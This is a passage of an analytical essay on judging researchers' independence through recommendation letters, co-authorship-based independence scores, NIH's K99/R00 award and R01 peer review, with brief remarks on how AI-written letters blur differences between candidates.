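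Omissions can be informative too. If an advisor writes two pages about a candidate's technique, diligence and good company but never mentions an idea of the candidate's own, the candidate may not have had many. But the advisor may also be a poor writer, or come from a country where people praise each other less, so it is better to phone the advisor about an omission than to reject the candidate because of it.

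How much a reader learns from a letter depends on the reader's experience. *Letters of Recommendation in the PhD Job Market* (Blickle and Parlatore, Liberty Street Economics, 2025) compares hiring committees to banks. A bank that lends repeatedly to one industry learns to spot good borrowers that other banks would miss. Similarly, someone who has read hundreds of letters in a field, many from the same advisors, knows which phrases an advisor uses for everyone and which are rare. A specialist in another field may miss the difference. Blickle and Parlatore tested their model on bank loans, not letters, so the comparison to hiring is only a plausible analogy.

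*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that some referees are more informative than others. It covers 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD programme, for which referees wrote letters and rated applicants on four five-point scales. Ratings rose more steeply with test scores among referees who wrote for several applicants than among those who wrote for only one. Bai and colleagues conclude that frequent writers distinguish better between applicants. But agreement with test scores is an odd standard for letters, which selectors want mainly for what the tests miss.

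### Predicting jobs and predicting research

Candidates with stronger letters tend to get better first jobs. After adjusting for PhD programme, field and other characteristics, Hirtle and Kovner found that candidates with a top recommendation were 17 percentage points more likely to start at one of the top 20 economics or finance departments. Only 6% of all candidates got such a job.

Slonimczyk found a similar pattern with a different method. He gave a language model each letter together with a sentence with a missing word, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to positive and negative words for the gap. Candidates with more positive letters did better on every measure of success he used, but the advantage was smaller when their referees disagreed. Other ways of measuring sentiment, including asking advanced chatbots, did not reproduce his results. That could mean his method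 is better, or that the results depend too much on the method.

None of this shows that the letters were accurate. Employers read them before deciding whom to hire, so even a worthless letter would predict jobs if employers believed it. Research output is a better test, and Hirtle and Kovner also counted publications up to three years after the PhD. A top recommendation was associated with 0.53 more papers in the top 100 journals, against an average of 0.79, and 0.39 more in the top eight, against an average of 0.16.

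However, a good first job may itself help someone publish, and an advisor who writes a strong letter may also recommend the candidate's work to journal editors. Hirtle and Kovner therefore tried to separate the letter's effect from the candidate's talent with an instrumental variable, something that changes the letter but should affect the candidate's career only through the letter.

Hirtle and Kovner used the letter writer's generosity as their instrument. Some professors recommend many students to top departments, and others hardly ever do. If generous and strict professors have equally good students on average, any difference in those students' careers should come from the letters. They estimated each writer's generosity, used it to predict the strength of each letter, and found that the predicted strength went with later success. The estimates barely changed. A top recommendation still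 raised the chance of a top-20 job by about 17 percentage points and the number of papers in the top eight journals by 0.39.

This argument fails if the best students tend to work with the most generous professors. Hirtle and Kovner think that is unlikely, because students mostly choose advisors by field and eminent professors don't necessarily write more positive letters. The argument also has a statistical problem, because more than half the writers had only one letter in the sample and many of the others probably had just a few. If the estimate of a professor's generosity includes the candidate's own letter, an exceptional candidate will make the professor look generous, and the result will still partly reflect the candidate's talent. The close match between the two sets of estimates would then be much less reassuring.

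If Hirtle and Kovner are right, letters partly cause the success they seem to predict. Two equally good economists could have different careers because one had a more enthusiastic advisor. Hirtle and Kovner's findings would then be strong evidence that letters affect careers, but weaker evidence that advisors can tell who will do good research.

Hall and colleagues had a cleaner test, because all their students had entered the same PhD programme. Referees gave an average rating of 1.60 to students who went on to publish at least three first-author papers, compared with 1.93 for those who were only ever middle authors and 1.82 for those who published nothing. Test scores, grades, interview ratings and months of research experience did not distinguish between the groups.

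The difference is only about a third of a step on a five-point scale, and the gap between the most productive students and those with no papers could be due to chance. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* also criticises the study for grouping students instead of calculating correlations, and for its range restriction. More importantly for judging readiness, these students published under an advisor, so the study shows that earlier mentors could recognise productive students but doesn't show that they could recognise independence.

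*A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) provides the broadest evidence. It found that letters had generally positive but weak correlations with grades, performance ratings and other results. Letters added some information about who would finish the degree, which depends heavily on motivation. However, as NeoAcademic notes, the largest analysis drew on 16 studies and most used only five or six, so the estimates are imprecise.

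It is hard to picture what a weak correlation means for a selector. If letter strength and later performance jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation r, the share of people with above-median letters who perform above the median is

0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians.

| Correlation | Above-median performers per 100 people with above-median letters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 53 |
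| 0.2 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 67 |

If letters correlate with performance at 0.2, 56 of every 100 people with above-median letters will perform above the median, compared with 50 of every 100 chosen at random. The relative advantage is larger when selecting only the very best. Under the same assumptions, about 17 of every 100 people with letters in the top tenth will also perform in the top tenth, compared with 10 by chance. Letters can therefore help a department choose among hundreds of applicants, but they are a poor basis for trusting any one person to work unsupervised.

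### Getting more from letters

One remedy is to ask every referee the same questions and collect ratings alongside the letter. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* reports limited evidence that standardising letters and asking referees to elaborate on their ratings both reduce differences between groups. According to the review, standardisation should also improve reliability and validity, but researchers still need to test this. The North Carolina ratings are encouraging, although most were bunched near the top.

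Better questions might distinguish candidates more clearly. To assess independence, a form could ask questions that an advisor can't answer by ticking "exceptional", such as which of the candidate's projects the advisor would have designed differently, or what the candidate did after an important experiment failed.

Committees also need a consistent way to use the answers. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues' meta-analysis of hiring and admissions, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that selectors predicted performance substantially less well when they combined evidence by overall impression instead of by formula. NeoAcademic suggests scoring each letter on a numerical scale and averaging that score with the other parts of the application. This would stop one memorable phrase from deciding the outcome, but it could discard nuances that experienced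 readers notice. A committee could keep some of those nuances by having its most experienced readers score the letters.

Several referees are better than one because their mistakes, which are common, partly cancel out. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* describes agreement between referees as poor, and Bai and colleagues found that referees often rated the same applicant differently.

The benefit depends on how independent the referees are. Let r be the correlation between one referee's rating and later performance, a the correlation between two referees' ratings of the same person, and k the number of referees. If all the referees are equally good, the correlation between their average rating and performance is

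r√(k / (1 + (k − 1)a))

Suppose that one referee's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with later performance (r), and that any two referees' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with each other (a). Averaging three referees' ratings raises the correlation with performance to about 0.27, so about 59 of every 100 people with above-median average ratings would perform above the median, instead of 56 with one referee. If a is 0.8 because the referees share the same mistakes, three of them raise the correlation only to about 0.21. This could easily happen if one referee is the advisor and the other two know the candidate mainly through the advisor. A former collaborator from another laboratory may know less about the candidate but add more information.

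A third remedy would be to keep a record of each referee's past recommendations. If one professor has recommended ten of her last twelve students to top departments and another has recommended two of his last twelve, the same recommendation means different things coming from each. Departments could also check what happened to those students. Experienced readers already do this from memory for the advisors they know, which puts candidates with little-known advisors at a disadvantage.

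The evidence for formal records is indirect. Bai and colleagues found that frequent letter writers were more informative, and Hirtle and Kovner's instrument relies on some writers being consistently more generous than others, but neither study tested whether keeping records improves hiring. An advisor may have only one or two students finishing each year, so a useful record could take a decade to build. It would also have to account for how much a strong letter itself helps a student's career, or it would reward advisors for being persuasive instead of accurate.

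### AI-written letters

AI makes it easier to write a good letter for a weak candidate. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) had medical school faculty rate letters for applicants to residency, the hospital training after medical school. The faculty didn't know that AI had written some of the letters.

| Average rating | Weaker candidates | Stronger candidates |
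|---|---|---|
| Letters by people | 2.85 | 3.63 |
| Letters by AI | 4.17 | 4.13 |

The faculty preferred the AI letters, but those letters didn't help them tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. The human letters separated the two groups by 0.78 points, while the AI letters put the weaker candidates very slightly ahead. An AI system might preserve more of the difference if the advisor took the time to write frank notes for it.

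Something similar has happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examined written proposals from workers on an online platform. Before language models were common, workers who put in more effort tended to write better proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models became common, employers responded much less to good proposals. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, the better ones tended to come from workers who had put in less effort.

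Applicants wrote those proposals about themselves, whereas an advisor has a reputation to protect. But advisors' letters have also been informative partly because they took effort to write. In Hirtle and Kovner's data, students with longer letters tended to get better jobs and publish more, perhaps because advisors took more trouble over students they admired. All those letters predate ChatGPT. An advisor can now produce three polished pages in a minute for a student they barely remember, so length is probably a much weaker sign of enthusiasm.

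Specific episodes in a letter are less reliable evidence than they used to be, because an AI system can write a convincing one from a candidate's CV and papers. A committee relying on such an episode may need to phone the advisor and ask what happened next. Ratings, named comparisons and the rank of department should remain more reliable, provided the advisor chooses them personally.

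## Testing independence in the postdoctoral years

A department hiring a postdoctoral researcher must work out how much of the candidate's record came from the candidate and how much from the laboratory. This is hardest for the candidates who look best, because impressive papers are easiest to collect in a laboratory that would have produced them without the candidate.

Two postdocs in the same cancer laboratory could each be the first author of three well-cited papers. One might have chosen her own questions, and dropped one of them when an early result made her doubt the method. The other might have run experiments that the principal investigator planned with him every Monday. He worked just as hard and deserves his first authorships, but he may not know what to do when the meetings stop. Their publication lists don't show this difference, and the principal investigator, who knows about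 it, has reasons to praise them both.

More papers from that laboratory would be just as ambiguous, so assessors look for things the researcher has done without the advisor. There is similar ambiguity when an AI system does good research on questions that people choose.

### Signs of independence

The best-known sign of independence is a paper without the advisor's name on it. The European Research Council (ERC) uses it for its Starting Grants, which give up to €1.5 million over five years, or more in some cases, to researchers no more than ten years past the PhD. Under the ERC's (2026) rules for its 2027 grants, applicants should already have shown potential for independence, for example by being the main author of an important publication or by having published something "without the participation of their PhD supervisor".

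This is a low bar. Either example is enough, so a main-author paper written with the PhD advisor qualifies. The examples also don't mention the postdoctoral advisor, who may have planned all of the applicant's work since the PhD. For the larger Consolidator Grant, the ERC expects evidence of independence itself, not just potential, but gives no example.

The ERC has some reason to keep the wording loose. When it explained its new time limits for applicants, it pointed out that opportunities for independence come at different stages in different fields, and that a career in mathematics or law is very different from one in the life sciences. The criterion also plays only a small part in selection. The ERC expects to award only about 373 Starting Grants in 2027, so an applicant needs far more than one paper written without an advisor.

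A paper without the advisor is also easy to arrange because, as Van den Besselaar and Sandström point out, advisors who know the rule can leave their names off. In applicants' CVs they found papers that listed a co-advisor as an author but not the main advisor. Single-author papers would be harder to fake, but in many sciences hardly anyone can do research alone.

Assessors can also ask whether the researcher works on a topic that the advisor doesn't. This is better evidence, because an advisor who has never studied a subject is less likely to have planned the work. But it takes more effort to check, and a title can make an old topic look new.

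Senior authorship is another sign of independence. In biomedicine, the last author is usually the person who led the work, so a postdoc in that position has probably directed somebody else. Author order isn't a useful sign in mathematics, where authors are mostly listed alphabetically. It also fails in very large teams. Van den Besselaar and Sandström quote a Swedish working group which noted that a young researcher in a big network may have many papers but no prominent place on any of them.

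A grant in the researcher's own name shows that reviewers thought the researcher could lead a project. But those reviewers read much the same papers and letters as the hiring committee. If the committee treats the papers, the letters and the grant as separate evidence, it counts some of the same evidence more than once.

Some research directors try to solve the attribution problem by writing a letter that states what percentage of the effort on each project was the candidate's. This is more useful than general praise, but it doesn't measure the candidate's judgement, because the postdoc with the Monday meetings might have done 90% of the work and had none of the ideas.

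NIH, the American funder of biomedical research, uses more practical signs to decide whether someone already counts as independent. It lists a full-time faculty position, dedicated laboratory space, start-up money, the right to hire staff and supervise graduate students, and permission to apply for research grants as a principal investigator. These signs are quick to verify, but they show what an institution allows someone to do. A new assistant professor can acquire all of them on the first day of the job without having learned anything since the day before.

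### Measuring distance from the advisor

Van den Besselaar and Sandström interviewed ERC panel members, who considered independence a major issue but had no clear way to measure it. They therefore combined several of these signs into one score, which they calculate from publication data. It has four parts:

- C is the advisor's centrality in the researcher's network of co-authors. It is high if the advisor has links to the best-connected people in the network, and the researcher's own centrality is 1.
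- K is the advisor's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among the advisor's contacts in that network who have also published with each other. A high value suggests that the advisor belongs to one tight group and doesn't connect the whole network.
- P is the share of the researcher's papers that the advisor did not co-author.
- T is the share of the researcher's topics on which the advisor has not worked.

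The score is

[(1 − C) + K + P + 2T] / 4

Software finds the topics by comparing reference lists, on the assumption that papers on the same subject cite the same work. The similarity of two papers is the number of references they share, divided by the square root of the product of their reference counts. Two papers with 40 references each that share 10 have a similarity of 10/40, or 0.25. The software then groups similar papers together. Van den Besselaar and Sandström include the advisor's papers from the ten years before the researcher's PhD to see who worked on a topic first. Otherwise a researcher whose advisor had followed them into a new field would look dependent.

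Suppose the student with the dye test has now published ten papers:

- She wrote four with her former advisor and two colleagues from the old laboratory. They cover two topics, and the advisor works on both.
- She wrote three with two new collaborators on a topic of her own.
- She wrote three with another two collaborators on a second topic of her own.

The advisor is not a co-author on six of the ten papers, so P is 0.6. Two of her four topics are her own, so T is 0.5. The advisor's contacts in her network have all published with each other, so K is 1. C is about 0.65 if every link between co-authors counts equally. Her score is (0.35 + 1 + 0.6 + 1)/4, or about 0.74.

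If the advisor had left his name off two of the four joint papers, her score would rise only to 0.79. If he had already been working on both of her new topics, her score would fall to 0.49. So the score is harder to manipulate than a count of papers without the advisor, mainly because topics count for so much of it.

That weight is somewhat arbitrary. Van den Besselaar and Sandström doubled T because it never exceeded 0.5 among the researchers they examined, but T can reach 1 for someone who has left all the advisor's topics. The total score can therefore reach 1.25, so it can't be read as a percentage.

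They tried the score on two pairs of researchers whom university managers had considered very promising. The researchers in each pair shared a specialty. In both pairs, the researcher with the higher citation impact left for industry and the other became a full professor.

| Researcher | Papers without the advisor | Topics without the advisor | Score | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, less cited | 83% | 43% | 0.76 | Professor |
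| Pair 1, more cited | 4% | 14% | 0.13 | Industry |
| Pair 2, less cited | 83% | 50% | 0.89 | Professor |
| Pair 2, more cited | 25% | 0% | 0.33 | Industry |

A simple count of papers published without an advisor can miss dependence on the advisors' topics. For the more cited researcher in the second pair, a quarter of the papers had neither of the two advisors as an author, which would easily satisfy the ERC's example. But every one of those papers was on a topic that an advisor already worked on. Van den Besselaar and Sandström considered whether the researcher was doing original work by linking the two advisors' fields, but rejected this explanation because the advisors had been publishing on those topics for years before the researcher arrived.

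Four people are far too few to validate a score. Someone guessing at random would pick the future professor in both pairs a quarter of the time, and Van den Besselaar and Sandström chose the weights after seeing these same four records. They call the work a proof of concept and want a large test of whether the score predicts success better than other measures. *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?* (2022) shows that such a test is feasible, since researchers can calculate independence scores on a large scale from the publication database Scopus. The main difficulty is identifying the advisors. One solution is to assume that a student's most frequent co-author during the PhD was the advisor.

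Even a large test would need to measure the right outcome. Committees choose professors partly because they look independent, so a score that predicts professorships may only reflect the committees' opinions.

The score also doesn't suit every field. In parts of physics everyone is an author of every paper, and in fields where most people publish alone there is no co-author network to measure.

Comparing texts avoids some of these problems. In *The Impact of Research Independence on PhD Students' Careers* (2021), Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin used text-analysis software to compare French doctoral theses in science and engineering with papers the students' advisors published at the time. Students whose theses were less like their advisors' work were somewhat more likely to start an academic career. But among those who did, the more independent ones later received fewer citations and had smaller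 networks of collaborators.

Those disadvantages make sense, because a student who continues the advisor's research can use the advisor's methods and contacts, and already has an audience for the results. Someone who starts a new line must build all of this while competing with people who didn't have to. The French results are correlations, so they don't show that independence caused either the jobs or the lower citations. But they suggest that a committee that ranks candidates by citations will tend to penalise the independence it says it wants.

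### Distance is not judgement

These measures all show how far someone has moved from an advisor, but not whether the move was wise. The imagined researcher with ten papers would still score 0.74 if she had used the MTT assay to count surviving cells in every new project and misread the results each time. Another researcher might make an excellent decision to stay on the advisor's topic, because it is the most important question in the field, and score close to zero.

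This objection is right that a high independence score is not, by itself, evidence of good research judgement. But distance helps assessors interpret good results, because it makes one competing explanation for them less likely.

Suppose that half of all postdocs have good research judgement. In a strong laboratory, 80% of them build a strong record, but so do 60% of the others, because the principal investigator corrects their mistakes. Away from the advisor, the figures are 50% and 10%. These numbers are invented, but they give a sense of the difference:

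- Of the postdocs with a strong record from inside the laboratory, 57% have good judgement.
- Of those with a strong record made away from the advisor, 83% do.

A strong record made away from the advisor is rarer and more informative than one made with the advisor. Working away from the advisor isn't a favourable sign without good results. On the same assumptions, only 36% of postdocs who did so and have a weak record have good judgement.

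Assessors therefore need to judge the quality of the separate work as well as how separate it is. They can do this by reading a few of the papers written without the advisor and asking the candidate why they chose those questions and what they gave up to pursue them. Assessors also need to check who else was involved, because, as Van den Besselaar and Sandström note, a young researcher can depend on other collaborators as much as on the advisor. A postdoc who leaves one dominant professor for another would look independent if assessors checked only for collaboration with the first.

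Many postdocs have no independent work for a funder to read, because nobody has let them do any. The funder can give them some independence and see what they do with it.

### Releasing a researcher in stages

NIH has done something like this since 2006 with its Pathway to Independence Award, usually called the K99/R00 after its two phases. The K99 phase pays for up to two more years of mentored research. The R00 phase then provides up to $249,000 a year for up to three years of independent research, but only if the researcher has made satisfactory progress and found a suitable faculty post.

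Under NIH's rules, applicants may have no more than four years of postdoctoral research experience and must make a convincing case that they need at least another year of mentoring. Someone who gets an independent post before the award begins is no longer eligible. So NIH is looking for people who are nearly ready for independence, which is hard to judge from an application.

In the application, candidates must explain how they will separate their research from the mentor's and set milestones for their own progress. The mentor must state which parts of the project the candidate can take with them. Having this commitment in writing is valuable because advisors can take back projects they have offered, as one did in Hijara and colleagues' study.

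During the K99 phase, the mentor evaluates the candidate every year. To start the R00 phase, the researcher must have accepted a full-time, tenure-track post or its equivalent. The new institution sends NIH an updated research plan, a short account of progress and a letter describing its support, and the K99 mentor provides a final evaluation. NIH staff review these documents without another full competition. If they refuse the move to the R00 phase, they send the researcher written reasons.

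NIH also puts conditions on the new employer. The researcher must be able to spend at least 75% of their working time on research, and the employer must give them the same salary and start-up money as a new hire without a grant. The job offer cannot depend on the award. These rules are sensible because someone with a heavy teaching load and an empty laboratory could fail even if they were ready for independence.

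The scheme has two advantages over a single decision. NIH gets more evidence before it releases most of the money, and everyone knows in advance what the researcher must do to get it.

However, the second decision depends heavily on the job offer. A department hires for many reasons, including which courses it needs someone to teach, and it knows that NIH has already picked the candidate. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95% of the 193 past awardees who answered a survey said the award had helped them compete for an independent post. Because NIH and the department each treat the other's choice as a sign of readiness, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

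The award also has no period of partly independent work between its two phases. The researcher has a mentor until the K99 ends and then runs a laboratory. Like the advisor's letter, the yearly evaluations describe how someone works with a mentor. A better test might let the researcher choose and run one small project during the K99 phase, with the mentor agreeing to intervene only if safety required it. NIH could then look at what the researcher chose and how they handled the first bad result.

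The attribution problem affects the original application too. Schmidt and colleagues, who work mostly at the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of NIH that funds cancer research, examined how reviewers there scored applications from 2010 to 2017. Among applications the reviewers discussed, the research plan score correlated with the overall score at 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the candidate score and 0.49 for the institution score. The research plan was also the only criterion on which the very best scores typically made an application good enough to fund, whatever its other scores were.

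NIH requires candidates to prepare the application with their mentors. If the research plan is the most important part, reviewers may partly be judging how well the mentor plans research. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that NIH consider new criteria that give more weight to the candidate's potential.

For applications due on or after October 12, 2027, NIH will merge the K99 with another award, the K22, to create the Career Transition to Research Independence Award, or KT1/R00 (NIH, 2026). The new award will keep the limit of four years' postdoctoral experience. According to a government forecast quoted in *NIH Is Retiring the K99/R00* (2026), a post by Granted, a company that helps people find grants, the two phases and the conditions for moving between them will stay essentially the same.

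The scoring will change more. NIH is reducing the five scored criteria to three: the candidate and their career development plans, the research plan, and the environment and mentorship. Reviewers are supposed to emphasise the candidate's development toward independence when scoring the first. That might make the research plan less dominant, but reviewers could also keep scoring as they did before.

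### Choosing able people or making them independent

Most people who win a K99 reach the second phase, the R00. Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, counted 3,456 awards from 2006 to 2021, excluding those in NIH's own laboratories. By the end of 2022, 2,701 of the researchers (78%) had started the R00. Another 426 had won their awards in 2020 or later and might still start it, so the eventual figure should be between 78% and 90%.

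The paper's abstract gives the share as about 89% a year, but that figure seems to be left over from an earlier draft. Woitowich and colleagues told their reviewers that they had overcounted second-phase awards and that the corrected average was 81.8%.

Awardees who drop out may still be ready for independent research. Schmidt and colleagues found that awardees who never applied for an independent NIH research grant had typically taken a job in industry, moved abroad or been unable to find a suitable faculty post.

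Woitowich and colleagues also measured how long researchers took to win a major NIH grant after starting the R00 phase. Men who moved to one of the 25 institutions with the most NIH funding took a median of 4.6 years, and had an 84.6% chance of ever winning one. For women who stayed where they had trained, at an institution outside the top 25, the median was 7.4 years and the chance was 60%. Assistant professors usually have six or seven years to earn tenure, so that difference can end a career. (The study inferred sex from first names, which will have caused some errors.)

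Staying at the same institution was the largest disadvantage. At any given time, researchers who stayed were about 29% less likely to win a major grant than otherwise similar researchers who moved. Grant reviewers may doubt that someone who still works near an old mentor is independent. Universities may also give internal candidates less start-up money, and some people may stay because nobody else made them an offer. Others stay because of a partner's job or a sick parent, which isn't evidence about their research judgement.

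All of these researchers won the award, so comparing them with each other cannot show the award's effect. Schmidt and colleagues compared people who won NCI's K99 between 2007 and 2017 with unsuccessful applicants and with postdocs who had won an F32, an NIH fellowship without an independent second phase. They split the unsuccessful applicants into those whose applications reviewers had discussed and those whose applications had scored too low for discussion.

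| Group | Applied for an independent NIH research grant | Won an R01 or equivalent | Winners as a share of those who applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| K99 awardees | 89.8% | 65.6% | 73% |
| Discussed but not funded | 55.9% | 32.4% | 58% |
| Not discussed | 47.7% | 18.6% | 39% |
| F32 fellows | 38.1% | 20.7% | 54% |

The last column divides the third by the second. Awardees were about twice as likely to win an R01 or equivalent as the applicants who came closest to getting the award. We would expect this difference if the award helped people become independent, but also if it did nothing and the reviewers were good at choosing people who would have succeeded anyway.

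Postdocs usually can't apply for these grants, so applying is a sign that someone has reached an independent post. If the discussed but unfunded group had applied as often as the awardees, and its applicants had still won at their actual rate, about 52% of the group would have won a grant instead of the 32.4% in the table. This suggests that roughly 20 of the 33 percentage points between the groups come from who reached a position to apply, and roughly 13 from how well they did afterwards. The first figure is probably too high, because the people who never applied might have been weaker applicants.

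So the award's main benefit, if it has one, may be to get researchers hired rather than to improve their judgement. Getting hired would still matter a great deal to them.

On average, awardees won their first R01 or equivalent ten years after the PhD, the same as F32 fellows and applicants who were discussed in review but not funded. NIH intended the award to speed up independence, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that it didn't. They may be too pessimistic, because the average covers only people who eventually won a grant. If the award helped some slower researchers win grants they would never have won otherwise, those researchers would raise the awardees' average time, which could hide a speedup among those who would have won grants anyway.

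NIH cut the limit on postdoctoral experience from five years to four for applications from 2014, and early studies found that awardees then took a year less to win a major grant. A rule that admits only people at an earlier stage could produce much the same result without changing how quickly anyone develops, so the opposite mistake would be to conclude from this that training became faster.

The best way to separate selection from the award's own effect would be to compare applicants who just got the award with those who just missed it. NCI usually funded applications with a score of 30 or lower, where lower is better. Reviewers can hardly tell a candidate who scores 29 from one who scores 32, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally able. If the winners still did much better, the money and time probably helped. If both groups did equally well, most of the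 large gap in the table would come from the reviewers' choices.

Schmidt and colleagues did not report that comparison, and outsiders can't make it because NIH doesn't publish the necessary data on unsuccessful applicants. Even with those data, the outcome would be winning another grant, and the reviewers who decide that can see the first award on the applicant's CV.

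## Reviewing a new investigator's grant

An assistant professor with no money for staff or equipment can't do much independent research. In American biomedicine the money usually comes from NIH, most often as an R01 grant. The scientists who review the application may never have met the applicant, but they see a detailed plan for work the applicant hasn't done yet, which thesis examiners and readers of letters mostly don't. The plan contains a question, a method and some idea of what the results would mean, so it is fairly direct evidence of research judgement. But former mentors, colleagues or an AI system may have improved the plan, and reviewers can't tell by how much.

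### One application, step by step

Suppose the student who misused the dye test now runs a small laboratory. She applies for an R01 to find out why some cancer cells survive chemotherapy, and this time she plans to count the living cells directly.

NIH staff send her application to a study section, a panel of scientists who work in related fields. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three members of the panel normally write critiques. Each also gives a preliminary score for "overall impact", meaning how likely the project is to have a lasting influence on its field. Scores run from 1 (best) to 9. Her reviewers give her 2, 3 and 4.

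The panel generally discusses only the half of its applications with the best average preliminary scores, and hers is in that half. Under NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, the three assigned reviewers announce their scores, and the first has three or four minutes to explain the strengths and weaknesses that mattered most. The other two get less time and may say they have nothing to add. Then the rest of the panel asks questions.

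Suppose the reviewer who gave a 4 doubted that she could finish in time, and another member points out that she has already collected half the samples. The reviewer changes the 4 to a 3, so the assigned reviewers' final scores now run from 2 to 3. Any panel member who wants to score outside that range has to give a reason. NIH averages everyone's scores and multiplies by ten, which gives her, say, a 27. For many applications it also calculates a percentile, which shows how the score ranks against others from the same study section.

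After the panel's review, staff at one of NIH's institutes read the reviews and propose a funding plan, an advisory council carries out a second review, and the institute's director decides which applications to fund. About half the institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff score within which they funded almost everything. NIH (2025) ended that practice from the January 2026 funding round. Directors must now weigh the whole review alongside their budget, the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of grants.

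At an August webinar (NIH, 2026), Jon Lorsch, the NIH deputy director who oversees grants to outside researchers, gave a good argument for the change. Three reviewers might all give one application a 3 and give another a 1, a 3 and a 6, and both could end up with a final score of 30. A payline treats the two as identical, even though one reviewer thinks the second is superb.

Recent applicants have also faced less familiar rules. Reed (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, reports that after a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, panels discussed only about a third of applications and labelled the middle third "competitive but not discussed". Institutes could fund applications from either group. DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, puts the overall success rate at about 13% in the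 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20%. The rate fell in large part because NIH now pays for many grants in full at the start. ACT for NIH's *The Mounting Toll of Multi-Year Funding on American Biomedical Research* (2026) gives the example of a grant of $500,000 a year for four years, which takes $2 million from the first year's budget when paid upfront and leaves less for other applicants.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing final scores. Applicants, staff and directors would learn only whether an application was in the top quarter, in the second quarter or not discussed. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that this would turn peer review into an eligibility screen. That seems right when money is so short. If NIH funds 13% of applications, roughly half of the top quarter must miss out, and staff would choose which ones to fund without knowing which the panel preferred.

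### Judging the person with a yes or no

NIH (2023) regrouped its five review criteria into three factors for most research grant applications due on or after January 25, 2025. Reviewers used to score the investigator and the institution from 1 to 9, as they did the science, but they no longer do so for these applications.

| Factor | What reviewers judge | How they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Whether the project fills a significant gap, and whether new ideas or methods add to its value | A score from 1 to 9 |
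| Rigour and feasibility | Whether the methods would give reliable results, and whether the work can be done in the time | A score from 1 to 9 |
| Expertise and resources | Whether the investigator and institution have what this project needs | "Appropriate", or a description of what is missing |

NIH made the change partly because scientists had complained about reputational bias. A panel might forgive a vague plan from a famous professor at a rich university and mark down a better one from an unknown applicant. Reviewers now judge an applicant's expertise only in relation to the proposed work and "as appropriate for their career stage". If reviewers find nothing missing, NIH tells them not to discuss expertise at the meeting.

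This means reviewers only have to decide whether the applicant can do the proposed project, not whether she is ready for independent research in general. That much narrower question is easier to judge from an application. The change should also help newcomers, because an applicant with ten papers can get the same top rating, "appropriate", as a rival with 200.

However, reviewers still know whose application they are reading, and reputation can affect the other two scores. A reviewer who trusts a well-known laboratory to sort out a vague method may give it a better score for rigour. Reed quotes an analysis of more than 123,000 applications from 2010 to 2013 which suggests this could matter a lot. A one-point difference in the score for approach went with a difference of 7.6 points in the final score, on a scale from 10 to 90, compared with only 1.0 for the investigator score. So either reputation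 had little influence under the old system, or most of its influence came through scores that reviewers still give.

Reed also reports results from the first round under the new framework, based on 31,432 sets of scores. A one-point difference in rigour was associated with a difference of 0.54 points in a reviewer's overall score, and a one-point difference in importance with 0.47. Reed takes this as a sign that importance now carries more weight, because approach used to count for more than twice as much as significance. This slightly overstates the change, because the new importance factor combines significance with innovation. The old weights of those two add up to 4.8, so approach counted for about 1.6 times as much as both together. Rigour now counts for about 1.15 times as much as importance, so the ratio has still fallen. NIH tells reviewers that importance should be the main driver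 of the overall score, but rigour still counts for slightly more.

None of these figures shows whether reputation matters less than before. NIH could find out by having some panels score applications with names removed and others score the same applications with names included. In March 2026, Reed listed evaluating the framework among the tasks still to be done.

### How new investigators fare

NIH's main category for newcomers is the early-stage investigator, someone within ten years of their final degree or clinical training who has not yet won an R01 or a similarly large NIH grant. Panels review their applications separately from those of established investigators, and institutes give them priority for funding. NIH (2026) reports these results for people who applied for new R01s and equivalent grants in fiscal year 2025. The last column is calculated from NIH's counts.

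| Applicants | Had an application discussed | Won a grant | Winners as a share of those discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage investigators | 62.2% | 18.9% | 30% |
| Other first-time applicants | 52.1% | 10.0% | 19% |
| Past winners about to run out of NIH money | 60.5% | 16.9% | 28% |
| Established investigators | 69.1% | 19.6% | 28% |

Early-stage investigators reached the discussion less often than established ones, but once there they did slightly better. We would expect this if panels scored them lower and institutes then made up some of the difference. Nora Volkow, who directs the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), said at the webinar that newcomers often score less well because writing a grant application takes practice. If she is right, panels are partly measuring skill at applying for grants, which is different from research judgement.

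First-time applicants who are past the ten-year limit do far worse. Many may have weaker applications, since some have presumably been trying for years. But they also lose the priority that early-stage investigators get, so a researcher who took a slow route to her first faculty post can face worse odds by the time she can apply.

The odds also change for everyone from year to year. Early-stage investigators had a success rate of 29.8% in 2023, 26.1% in 2024 and 18.9% in 2025. In fiscal year 2026, NIH funded a record 1,648 of them (NIH, 2026), even though the total number of research project grants fell again (AAMC, *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding*, 2026). The same application might have failed in 2025 and succeeded in 2026. A first R01 therefore shows that a researcher beat the competition in a particular year, under that year's priorities, rather than that she met a fixed standard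 of readiness.

### Whether reviewers agree

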